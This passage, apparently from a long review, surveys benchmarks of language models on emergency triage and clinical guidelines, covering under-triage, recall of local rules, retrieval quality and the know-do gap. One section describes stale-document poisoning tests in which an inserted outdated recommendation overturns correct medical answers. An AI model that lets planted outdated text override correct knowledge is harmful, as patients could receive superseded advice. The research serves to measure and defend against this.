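The second study tested six models on Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes, using the plainest of the 16 variants. The team rewrote each vignette in words a patient might use, keeping every fact, and a second physician checked the rewrites. The team then combined the two wordings with two answer formats. Two language models converted the free-text replies to letter answers.

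| Patient's message | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all of Mount Sinai's rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text no longer helped. With the original wording, it made almost no difference to overall accuracy, and with the patient's wording, accuracy was nearly six points lower than when models answered with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation restores performance. They attribute the change partly to their first set of cases and partly to having altered several things at once.

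The last column covers the same four emergency vignettes as the 51.6%, and its figures vary far more. In free text, every under-triaged answer was graded C ("within 24 to 48 hours"). The models typically told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or no test was available. Mount Sinai's scale has no option for same-day care, and the two grading models were told to mark the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they often graded this advice C. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text replies made urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, which the patient could have supplied in a real conversation.

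Some of the difference may still come from the advice itself. The models wrote a new reply for each format, and the team acknowledges that it cannot distinguish a change in the recommendation from a change in how the graders classified it. "Be seen today" is also less urgent than "go now", and a patient with ketoacidosis who follows it could go hours longer without treatment. The checking physician rated two of these emergency answers as safe and correctly placed at C, but one doctor's view of two answers is limited evidence.

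### What remains of the 51.6%

The Macquarie team did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. According to Mount Sinai's log, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, which is smaller and older than the main models in the rebuttal. Better results from those models cannot show that ChatGPT Health was safe.

The rebuttal contains evidence against ChatGPT Health. In the asthma vignette with test results, the patient had low oxygen, a peak flow well below their personal best, and raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues read as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. Given Mount Sinai's exact prompt, the six newer models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16 variants. The format was identical, so it cannot explain the difference, but the 16 variants included distracting remarks and the 12 runs did not.

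The asthma vignette without test results is weaker evidence. It omits the oxygen, peak flow and carbon dioxide readings but keeps D as the only correct answer. The physician who audited the rebuttal's answers did not think D was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. With the original prompt, the six models chose D in only 4 of 12 runs. ChatGPT Health chose it in 1 of 16, on the plain variant. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could therefore report that ChatGPT Health missed just one of the four emergencies in their plain form. That figure is accurate, but it makes the product look better than its full results on this vignette do.

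The rebuttal also doesn't affect Mount Sinai's finding about suicide warnings. ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a crisis banner when a user may be at risk. For a patient who was considering suicide and had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. This result depends only on whether the banner appeared, so it involves no answer letters or grader.

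So the study is good evidence that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health handled one serious asthma case badly, in a way that stronger models did not, but it is little evidence that the service misses half of all emergencies. OpenAI has since updated its models. In June, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that the free default model had become comparable to OpenAI's frontier models on the company's own health tests.

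### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found far fewer missed emergencies. It used 112 psychiatric vignettes, written by GPT-5.4 and screened by a psychiatrist, and a similar four-letter scale in which B meant an assessment within a week. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and again every miss was a C. Their other 763 wrong answers were all too urgent. For cases that belonged at B, they were right only 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

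In this study, the answer format made little difference. When the team replaced lettered answers with a one-sentence recommendation that included timing, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 58.9%, and the chatbots recognized 96.2% of emergencies, up from 94.4%. A single sentence leaves little room for the conditional plans that caused problems in the Macquarie study, which may be why free text didn't lower scores. The marking was also reasonably reliable, as the grader and two human coders agreed with a kappa of 0.741.

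The answer key was less reliable. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes and agreed with one another with a kappa of only 0.502. They disagreed most about the middle levels, where the chatbots also scored worst. The chatbots missed 8.1% of emergencies when scored against the clinicians' consensus, compared with 5.5% when scored against the original key. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

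The 5.5% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, because the illnesses were different and each chatbot received a complete account, typically more than 500 words long, with an instruction to perform psychiatric triage. A closer comparison comes from testing OpenEvidence, an AI system built for medicine, on Mount Sinai's benchmark. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies and none of those that came with test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 18 of the 32 emergencies with test results.

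Weilnhammer and colleagues also examined why accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8% across chatbots. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in how urgent a case had to be to get a given letter. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. When the researchers shifted each chatbot's letters by a fixed rule, accuracy improved on newly worded versions of the same cases and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before.

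## Do models know what the guidelines say?

A model may get a vignette wrong because it can't recall the rule or because it misapplies a rule it can recall. The difference matters because software can look up a missing rule for the model. A rule-supplied test can distinguish the two by repeating the question with the relevant guideline text in the prompt. Such tests suggest that models recall old, widely quoted recommendations well, but recent or local ones much less reliably.

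### The same question with and without the rule

The most detailed evidence comes from *AusClinBench*, the Australian test by the general practitioner Daniel Epstein. Its 142 vignettes cover billing under the public insurance scheme, Medicare (52), immunization and screening (33), eligibility for subsidized medicines (24), warning signs that call for urgent care (20) and doctors' legal duties (13). Between July and October 2026, Epstein tested 28 models on them, both "blind" (without the rule) and with the exact clause the answer key was based on. The models could decline to answer.

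An invented case shows how he sorted the results. Suppose a government offers a two-dose shingles vaccine "free from age 65 to anyone who has not completed the course". Until last year the minimum age was 70. A 67-year-old man who has had one dose asks whether the second is free, and the correct answer is yes. The table shows the four possible outcomes and how many times each occurred in the real test.

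| Blind | With the rule | Outcome | How it might happen here | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct | The model knows the rule | 2,607 |
| No | Yes | Recall failure | It uses the old age limit until it sees the new one | 684 |
| No | No | Reasoning failure | It sees the rule but treats one dose as a full course | 81 |
| Yes | No | Distracted | It knows the age limit, then misreads the supplied wording | 26 |

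Recall failures made up 684 of the 791 failed pairs (86%). When the prompt included the clause, every model answered at least 90% of these questions correctly.

Some clauses contained part of the answer. One question asks whether a medical practice may quote genuine Google reviews on its website, and what the maximum fine is. Only 12 of the 28 models answered correctly without the clause, but all 28 did with it, because it bans testimonials and states the fine. For 37 questions, the clause stated part of the answer word for word. Recall failures made up 92% of the failures on those questions and 81% on the others, so copying from the clause explains only a little of the result.

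The term "recall failure" also covers several different problems. The model may have learned an older version of the rule or no version at all, and on a yes-or-no question it may have just guessed wrong the first time.

Models sometimes misapplied rules they had been given. One clause allowed exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied, even with that clause in the prompt. We can't conclude much from the overall rates of reasoning failure (2.4% of pairs) and distraction (0.8%), though, because 2.8% of one model's results changed when Epstein ran it twice on identical questions.

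### Wrong answers and refusals

Blind accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Across all models, it was lowest on subsidized medicines (56.0%) and highest on immunization and screening (87.6%). Models show near-perfect recall on the Chinese physicians' benchmark, so this wide spread is a reason not to assume that a model that knows one country's guidelines knows another's.

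Epstein also reported each model's confident-error rate, the share of questions on which it gave a wrong answer without declining. This ranged from 6.6% to 47.8%. For safety it matters more than accuracy if the product can pass declined questions to a person. The person can then look up the rule, whereas a confident wrong answer reaches the clinician looking just like a correct one. Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly on this measure:

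| Model | Correct | Confidently wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Small | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% |

Kimi K2.6 was only about two points more accurate than Mistral Large but gave far fewer wrong answers. The comparison between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Small is less certain, because Epstein ran the Claude model through a different service whose settings he could not fully record. The confident-error rate can't replace accuracy, because a model that declined every question would make no confident errors but be useless. Nobody checked whether the models declined the right questions.

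The percentages are a poor measure of clinical safety. Billing rules make up 37% of the questions, and a mistake there usually costs money. Independent reviewers have not yet checked Epstein's answer keys, and at least one key was out of date. He also didn't test any clinicians. A doctor working from memory might score below 56% on the subsidy rules, and Epstein notes that prescribing software normally supplies those details.

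### Old rules, foreign rules and invented ones

Epstein tried to trace the source of the wrong answers. The ten models he tested in July gave 571 wrong answers blind, and he could classify 153 of them. Of these, 66% matched a superseded Australian rule, 22% matched another country's rule, and 12% were values that he confirmed were in no rule. The other 418 remain unexplained, so these shares may not hold for errors in general. Matching a wrong number to an old rule is probably easier than establishing that no rule ever contained it. If so, invented answers make up more than 12% of errors.

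One question in the full test was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. Without the guideline clause, all 28 models got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the previous Australian rule. All 28 got it right when given the clause. On a second question, about treating ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance.

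*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied outdated knowledge on a larger scale. The researchers used language models to compare successive editions of guidelines and write 721 multiple-choice questions about points that had changed. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time.

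Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, rather than dropping sharply for those published after a model's training cutoff. They suggest this is because established recommendations appear in many more documents than new ones do. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found a similar pattern in medical advice that had been reversed. Twelve models got full or nearly full marks on reversals that were years old. On recent ones, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-4o 76%, though those questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

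*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) also supports this explanation. Wang and Chen wrote questions from 8,533 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that collects and weighs all the studies on a medical question. GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly, with an accuracy of 59.1% for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for the most-cited. Older reviews have had more time to collect citations, but accuracy did not rise steadily with a review's age, so how often other documents mention a finding seems to matter in itself. This puts a new recommendation at a disadvantage, because the one it replaced may have been cited for years.

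Models evidently learn many old and new recommendations without reliably learning when each one applied. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier edition had recommended, and named its year, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were for current editions. The researchers also asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers switched from old to new at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases.

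Wang and Chen's best results were on 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association, where GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored 94.0%. It scored 60.3% on the Cochrane questions and 56.3% on questions from guidelines written as continuous prose. Much of that difference may come from the question format. Each heart question included the recommendation and asked whether evidence supported it, and "yes" is a good guess for something a medical society has published. The model never had to produce a recommendation, so the 94.0% is weak evidence that it had learned the recommendations.

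### Looking the rule up

If most failures come from poor recall, the obvious remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Epstein tried a simple version in July by giving ten models live web search but no clause. Every model improved, scoring between 84% and 95%. Search did no harm even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was an old or foreign rule, although he had expected it to. This was a single run under the test's original marking, so the scores are not directly comparable with the later ones.

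The exact clause helped so much partly because supplying it amounts to perfect retrieval. A real product has to find the right document, in the right edition, and pick out the relevant sentence from everything it retrieves. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports how well a typical system does this, as judged by 18 medical experts. The system retrieved 16 passages for each of 200 medical questions. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model used them in its answer.

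Retrieval of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a strong model, by 2.6 percentage points on five sets of medical questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. The team recovered most of the loss by improving the search queries and filtering out irrelevant passages, but GPT-5.4 still did no better than it had without retrieval.

This result and Epstein's web-search result, which seem to conflict, came from different kinds of questions. Kim and colleagues mostly tested established medical knowledge, which GPT-5.4 already had, so the retrieved text could add little and could still mislead it. Epstein asked about local rules that the models often lacked. Kim and colleagues note that their benchmarks rarely cover recently updated guidelines or a hospital's own protocols, where retrieval could help most.

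When a model doesn't know the answer, its accuracy depends on how good the search is. Wang and Chen took 500 Cochrane questions that GPT-5 had answered wrongly and asked them again with different texts in the prompt. GPT-5 answered 79% correctly with the abstract of the right review, 23% with three abstracts from a search of PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and 10% with random abstracts. The search deliberately excluded the right review, so a real search could do better than 23%.

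Search software that takes several steps by itself does not solve the problem either. GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations rose by 5.6 points when Guan and colleagues gave it one such tool, but fell by 3.2 points with another. In one failure, the software found the right guideline and then added web pages that conflicted with it.

The evidence on commercial products is disputed. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models outscored OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants sold to clinicians. According to a news article from the medical publisher JMIR, both companies criticized a later version of the study, and OpenEvidence asked for its retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method.

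### When the retrieved rule is out of date

Retrieval can also replace a correct answer with an outdated one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with recommendations that guidelines later withdrew or narrowed, such as routine vitamin D and calcium to prevent fractures. They took questions that a model had answered correctly unaided and added a sentence giving the old recommendation and its year. This overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B, both small models.

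When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The extra errors may not be the models' fault, since they did as they were told, but a developer who wants answers based on approved documents might well write such an instruction. Stronger models are vulnerable too. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, although the prompt probably included the instruction to follow the document.

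Adding dates to the documents is not enough to prevent this. For 50 reversed recommendations, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old text the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the text was still valid on one date and not the other. The models' answers changed little. But when the prompt included the date the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right answer for both dates in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

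A guideline's publication date doesn't show whether it is still in force, because a ten-year-old guideline may be current and last year's may already have been replaced. Anyone building a guideline library for a model should therefore remove lapsed recommendations or record when each one lapsed and what replaced it.

Web search did little harm in Epstein's test, even though some outdated rules were easier to find than the current ones. One likely reason is that a live search returns several pages, which may include the newer rule, whereas Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the old one. Epstein did not test supplying a superseded clause, so we can't infer from his 86% how a product with an outdated library would perform.

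### Retraining, and using the new text in full

Developers can also train a model on the new rules. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company iFlytek's healthcare business, tested this with current US cancer guidelines. The best of four training formats raised a small model's accuracy at determining a cancer's stage from 57.6% to 64.8%. Basic retrieval raised it only to 59.6% and lowered the model's score on a general test of clinical conversations. But developers have to repeat the training whenever the guidelines change.

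The retrained model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, an older test built from the same guidelines' decision trees. Huang and colleagues say this is because the guidelines have since changed and the answer key is largely outdated. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on those questions, which would mean either that it was giving old advice or that the key is less outdated than they believe.

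Models can give incomplete answers even when they have the current guideline text. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline, then checked whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included everything that had changed. Of the answers from the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 98.0% reflected the change and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% were complete. An incomplete answer might recommend a new drug but leave out the condition that limits who should take it.

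The 91.6% is close to what models achieved in Epstein's test when they were given the rules. Completeness is a harder standard, because these answers had to convey a whole recommendation, while Epstein's questions usually asked for one or two facts. A small model that Zeng and colleagues studied in more detail was less likely to give a complete answer when the new recommendation was long. Telling it to prioritize the new text made it repeat outdated advice less often, but did not make its answers noticeably more complete.

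GPT-5 identified the changes, verified them and marked the answers. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers and were stricter, judging 52.0% complete, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5. Some of the omissions were harmless, but 61 of the 144 answers that the clinicians found incomplete were also clinically wrong. The sample included extra cases of certain kinds of change, so that proportion may not apply to guideline updates in general.

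## Does a model that knows a guideline apply it to a patient?

Two large benchmarks from 2026 suggest that language models know far more guideline content than they use. On one, models answered nearly every question about guidelines correctly but earned less than half of the available points on patients' laboratory reports. On the other, models recognized most of the recommendations a doctor made in a conversation, but often left them out when answering the patient themselves. The gap is probably real, but both tests exaggerate it. Their results also seem to contradict those of *AusClinBench*, where most failures disappeared once the prompt included the rule.

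### From recall questions to laboratory reports

Med Evidence Bench is the test presented in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, which came out in November 2026. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals worked on it. It has three levels, and the model gets less help at each one:

- 319 multiple-choice questions name a guideline and ask what it recommends.
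- 852 written cases state the clinical question and give only the facts needed to answer it.
- 365 laboratory reports from real patients state no question. They include results that have nothing to do with the problem, so the model must work out what is wrong before it can apply any rule.

One of the reports comes from a patient with fatty liver disease, and the unstated problem is the risk of liver scarring. A good answer would pick out the liver enzymes and combine them with the patient's age and platelet count to calculate an index called FIB-4. It would then find the guideline's rule for interpreting the index, place the patient in a risk group, and suggest a next step, such as a scan to measure liver stiffness.

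The team tested ten models and scored each by the share of rubric points it earned, from 0 to 1. Scores on the recall questions ranged from 0.975 to 0.997, so the weakest model got 311 of the 319 right. Scores were lower on the written cases, from 0.292 to 0.658, and on the laboratory reports, from 0.182 to 0.447. Eight of the ten models did worse on the reports than on the cases.

The best models on the cases were often not the best on the reports. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first on the cases and second on the reports. OpenEvidence rose from seventh to first, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second to seventh and Qwen3.8-Max from third to ninth. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only ten models, the true value could be anywhere from -0.51 to 0.73. The team had to use OpenEvidence through its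 website, so the test conditions for OpenEvidence differed from those for the other nine models.

For the laboratory reports, the physicians sorted the rubric points into six stages of reasoning. The table shows the average score of the ten models at each stage.

| Stage | What the model has to do | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Pick out the relevant and abnormal results | 0.770 |
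| Calculation | Work out and interpret an index such as FIB-4 | 0.392 |
| Evidence matching | State the rule that applies and name its source | 0.165 |
| Evidence application | Use the rule to reach a diagnosis, stage or level of risk | 0.366 |
| Recommendation | Propose suitable next steps | 0.160 |
| Avoiding critical errors | Avoid mistakes such as altering a result or misusing a threshold | 0.955 |

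The models usually identified which results mattered, but seldom stated the rule or recommended what the physicians wanted. Their high score for avoiding critical errors is less reassuring than it looks, because a vague answer contains few errors of any kind. An overall ranking can also hide poor performance at individual stages. Baichuan-M4 had the highest total score on the benchmark, but the lowest of the ten models for identifying information and for recommending next steps, where it scored 0.082.

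The OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released in July 2026 and scored 0.374 on the cases and 0.313 on the reports. None of the ten models came from Anthropic or Google, so the results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

### Recognizing advice and giving it

Tan and colleagues published the second benchmark, CPGBench, in March 2026. They collected 3,418 guidelines, dating from 2015 to August 2025, from nine countries and regions and two international organizations. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from them. For each one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor includes the recommendation in their advice to a patient.

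The team used every conversation in two tests. In the recognition test, a model read the whole conversation, listed any guideline recommendations it contained, and gave the titles of the guidelines they came from. In the other test, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the doctor first gave the recommended advice. The model then wrote the doctor's next reply, without being told that a guideline was involved. GPT-4o graded the reply by checking whether it contained the recommendation.

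| Model | Recognized the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

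Every model recognized more recommendations than it followed, by 16 to 58 percentage points. Tan and colleagues call this a "know-do" gap, a term from research on doctors. The comparison is loose, because that research uses vignettes to measure what doctors know, while this study counts a model's reply to a written case as what it does.

The figures are also old, since all eight models came out between April 2024 and August 2025. The share of recommendations followed rose 21 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so current models would probably do better still. Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on this test. Outsiders would struggle to produce them because the team did not release the conversations, citing medical bodies' restrictions on redistributing their guidelines.

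### How much of the gap comes from the tests

The recognition scores are weak evidence of what the models knew beforehand. The advice was already in the conversation, so a model could find it by looking for anything the doctor recommended. The results suggest that the models did this. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, recognized 79.4% of the recommendations and GPT-5 recognized 79.5%, and it's hard to believe that the two know guidelines equally well. Naming the source did require memory, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as Llama-3-8B on that task. But a doctor can know a treatment rule well without remembering the title of the document it came from, so the title score probably understates knowledge as much as the recognition score overstates it. Neither score is therefore a sound measure of knowledge for calculating the gap between what a model knows and what it applies.

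Med Evidence Bench has a better measure of recall, since answering required knowing what the guideline recommended, although the multiple-choice format made this easier. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the nasopharynx, the part of the throat behind the nose, removing the answer options from 71 physician-checked recall questions lowered accuracy by 7.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.7 for GPT-4.1 and 15.5 for GPT-5.1. Drops of that size would put recall on Med Evidence Bench between about 0.82 and 0.93, still far above the scores on patient cases.

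The larger problem is how both benchmarks mark the patient cases. In Tan and colleagues' test, a sound reply can fail because it omits the one recommendation the grader checks for. One of the examples they gave the grader involves a guideline on screening adults with Down syndrome for diabetes every three years from age 30. The sample reply tells the patient that this is a routine check, mentions last year's slightly raised cholesterol, and proposes some blood tests and a physical examination. It scores zero because it doesn't mention diabetes. The reply is vague but fine as a first answer to a nervous patient. The doctor could bring up diabetes a minute later, but the test gives the model only one turn.

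Clinicians checked whether the recommendation could reasonably come next in the shortened conversations, and they gave full marks to more than 92% of them in every region. This shows that the recommendation would fit at that point, but not that a good doctor would have to give it then.

The grader's instructions also make it too easy for a reply to count as following some recommendations. If a guideline advises against a treatment, a reply that never mentions the treatment can count. So can any reply that doesn't contradict a very general aim, such as improving the patient's quality of life. Models can also follow a recommendation without knowing the guideline. The team looked at 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed advice published after its release. Some of that advice had been carried over from older editions, and some needed only common sense or tact. One guideline, for example, says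 to refer pregnant women who have had weight-loss surgery to their surgical unit for advice on vitamins. These faults raise the scores, while testing in a single turn lowers them, and the published data don't show which effect is larger.

On Med Evidence Bench, the marking problem is that models lose points for not naming a source, even though the prompt didn't include that instruction. They lose these points in the evidence-matching stage, where every model scored lower than it did on applying evidence. This suggests that the models often used rules they didn't cite.

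Removing this penalty would not close the gap. Evidence matching makes up about a third of the criteria that earn points on the laboratory reports. If all the criteria had equal weight, leaving out evidence matching would raise the average score by roughly 0.08. Scores were just as low at the recommendation stage, which did not involve naming a source. That stage may have a similar problem, though, since a model asked to interpret a report might reasonably stop before suggesting what to do next.

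The penalty may matter more on the written cases. About three-quarters of the criteria that earn points in those cases belong to a category that includes identifying and tracing the evidence behind a judgment. Models averaged 0.236 in this category across the whole benchmark, compared with 0.543 for clinical reasoning.

*T2D-Bench* (2026), a diabetes test, is an extreme example of how marking can affect scores. It required answers to contain the benchmark's own labels for the rules and mechanisms involved. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 0 out of 30 on cases where several lifestyle factors conflicted, although many of their answers were clinically plausible. Both scored 23 out of 23 on cases about kidney function and drug safety. After the developers added a step that made the models list the required labels, both scored 100 out of 100 on the full test. We can learn almost nothing from this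 increase about how well the models treat diabetes.

### Why omissions still matter

Some omissions are real failures rather than marking problems. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a survey of such tests, argues that leaving out required content is more common and more dangerous than stating something false. It cites work by Ismail and colleagues, who had clinicians write a rubric weighted by importance. Models covered most of the administrative and communication points but frequently left out urgent ones, such as when to send a patient to emergency care or which treatments to avoid, a pattern that a simple count of covered points would have hidden.

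Tan and colleagues' results somewhat support the argument. They used a language model to pick out 6,632 recommendations where an omission or delay could lead to severe harm within hours or days. All eight models tested followed these slightly less often than the full set, with GPT-5 at 61.3% and Llama-3-8B at 16.7%. If the models were mostly skipping minor advice that could wait, they should have followed the urgent recommendations more often than the rest. However, the instructions told the sorting model to count ambiguous recommendations as safety-critical, so the subset probably includes some advice that a doctor could safely leave for later, which weakens the evidence.

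Not every omission is harmful, either. In Zeng and colleagues' study, clinicians judged fewer than half of the incomplete answers clinically wrong. Most of the incomplete answers came from a small model, so the proportion may differ for other models.

### Measuring the gap more directly

A fair test of the gap would ask the same model about the same rule twice, first as a plain question and then as a patient case, and count how often it passed the first and failed the second. Neither large benchmark does this. The three levels of Med Evidence Bench cover different clinical content, and its team says they also differ in response format, rubric and the information supplied, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to difficulty alone. The team also didn't test physicians, who might not cite a Chinese consensus statement either if asked to interpret the same report.

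*NPCBench* comes somewhat closer, because it tests applying a single rule separately from planning a patient's care. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.0% on recall and 92.5% on applying a single rule, so it had almost no trouble applying what it knew on this material. It scored only 71.9% on planning a whole case, which involves several factors at once. The planning tasks had different content and scoring, so some of the drop may come from the test. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 63.5% and 51.8% on planning after scoring nearly the same as each other on recall and single rules, so a test of guideline knowledge alone would have shown little difference between them.

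In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked within individual responses for a gap between knowing a guideline and applying it. They gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most based on US guidelines, and required both an explanation and a final decision. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation mentioned the correct next step but the final decision was different. Because the explanation and decision came from the same response about the same patient, differences in content or format between two sets of questions can't explain this mismatch.

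The 3.1% to 9.1% range is still only a rough measure. The scoring software detected whether the explanation mentioned the right step, but a model can mention a step without knowing that it is right. For example, when a guideline allowed two or three treatments, a cautious model would often list them all and then ask for more information instead of choosing. But the method also misses cases where a model knew the rule and never wrote it down. A small gap between explanation and decision doesn't prove good judgment, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest figure, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its readiness to commit to an answer, often the wrong one.

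All this evidence suggests that there is a real gap between knowing a guideline and applying it, but that for a single, clearly relevant rule the gap is much smaller than the headline figures imply. It seems to widen when the model has to combine several rules or decide which one matters.

### Why supplying the rule helped so much in Australia

Models tested on Med Evidence Bench seem to recall guidelines almost perfectly but apply them poorly. The results of *AusClinBench* alone might suggest instead that models apply guidelines well and that their only problem is recalling them.

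The results conflict because the two tests give models different information and require different kinds of answers. Differences between models can't explain the conflict, because several were tested on both. Kimi K3 answered 78.1% of the Australian questions correctly without the clause but scored only 0.442 on the Chinese written cases and 0.345 on the laboratory reports. Qwen3.8-Max answered 57.4% of the Australian questions correctly and scored 0.448 on the cases and 0.213 on the reports.

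| Test | Question stated? | Rule supplied? | What the answer must contain | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian rules, with the clause | Yes | Yes | Usually one or two facts | 90% or more |
| Australian rules, from memory | Yes | No | Usually one or two facts | 51.5–92.7% |
| Chinese written cases | Yes | No | Several rubric points | 0.292–0.658 |
| Chinese laboratory reports | No | No | Several rubric points | 0.182–0.447 |
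| Conversations with a missing reply | No | No | One particular recommendation | 21.8–63.2% |

The Australian clause reminds the model of a rule and shows which of the rules that could apply to the patient matters. The question itself already narrows the choice. The one about Google reviews, for example, named the issue, so the model only had to compare one clause with one set of facts. With a laboratory report, the model has to identify the problem, recall the rule and decide what to do without that help.

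The Australian result is therefore about applying a rule that someone has already found, and doesn't show that models can tell which rule a patient needs. The same model could produce both the Australian and the Chinese results, because the Chinese results don't show that models would misapply a rule they had been given.

The table also suggests that having to notice the problem explains less of the low Chinese scores than one might expect. The written cases, like the Australian questions, state the question and give the facts, yet the ten models averaged only 0.40 on them. Removing the question and adding irrelevant results lowered the average to 0.29. Most of the drop from near-perfect recall came earlier, between the multiple-choice questions and the written cases, where the marking also changed from a single correct option to a rubric. The levels differ in content, so this comparison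 is rough, but it is a good reason to suspect that the rubric, which gives credit for evidence and sources, accounts for much of the drop.

Results from tests that supply the guideline and ask for a free-text answer fit this explanation. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 3,200 patient scenarios, each with the exact guideline excerpt it required. The model's treatment plans followed the guideline 96.2% of the time, and 92.4% of the time when it was given the whole guideline and had to find the relevant part itself. Serious departures from the guideline were rare, at 0.18% and 0.34% respectively. The model evidently had little trouble writing a plan in its own words once it had the rule, and having to search one guideline lowered its score by only about four points. However, Gemini models also wrote and marked this test, so the true error rate may be higher.

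Even when the rule is in the prompt, a model's score depends heavily on the marking standard. In Zeng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored much lower for completeness than for clinical correctness. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* uses a stricter standard. It supplies the guideline and checks whether a model follows the whole series of decisions that lead to a treatment, so a correct final answer isn't enough. After testing 16 models this way, its authors concluded that reliable decision support remains a challenge.

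Giving a model a patient's results with no question attached, along with current guidelines to consult, would settle the disagreement between the two benchmarks, but neither tested this combination. The Australian test always stated the question, and the Chinese team did not add retrieval to its general-purpose models. A hospital that connects a model to both its records and its guidelines would be giving it this task.

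## At which step does applying a guideline go wrong?

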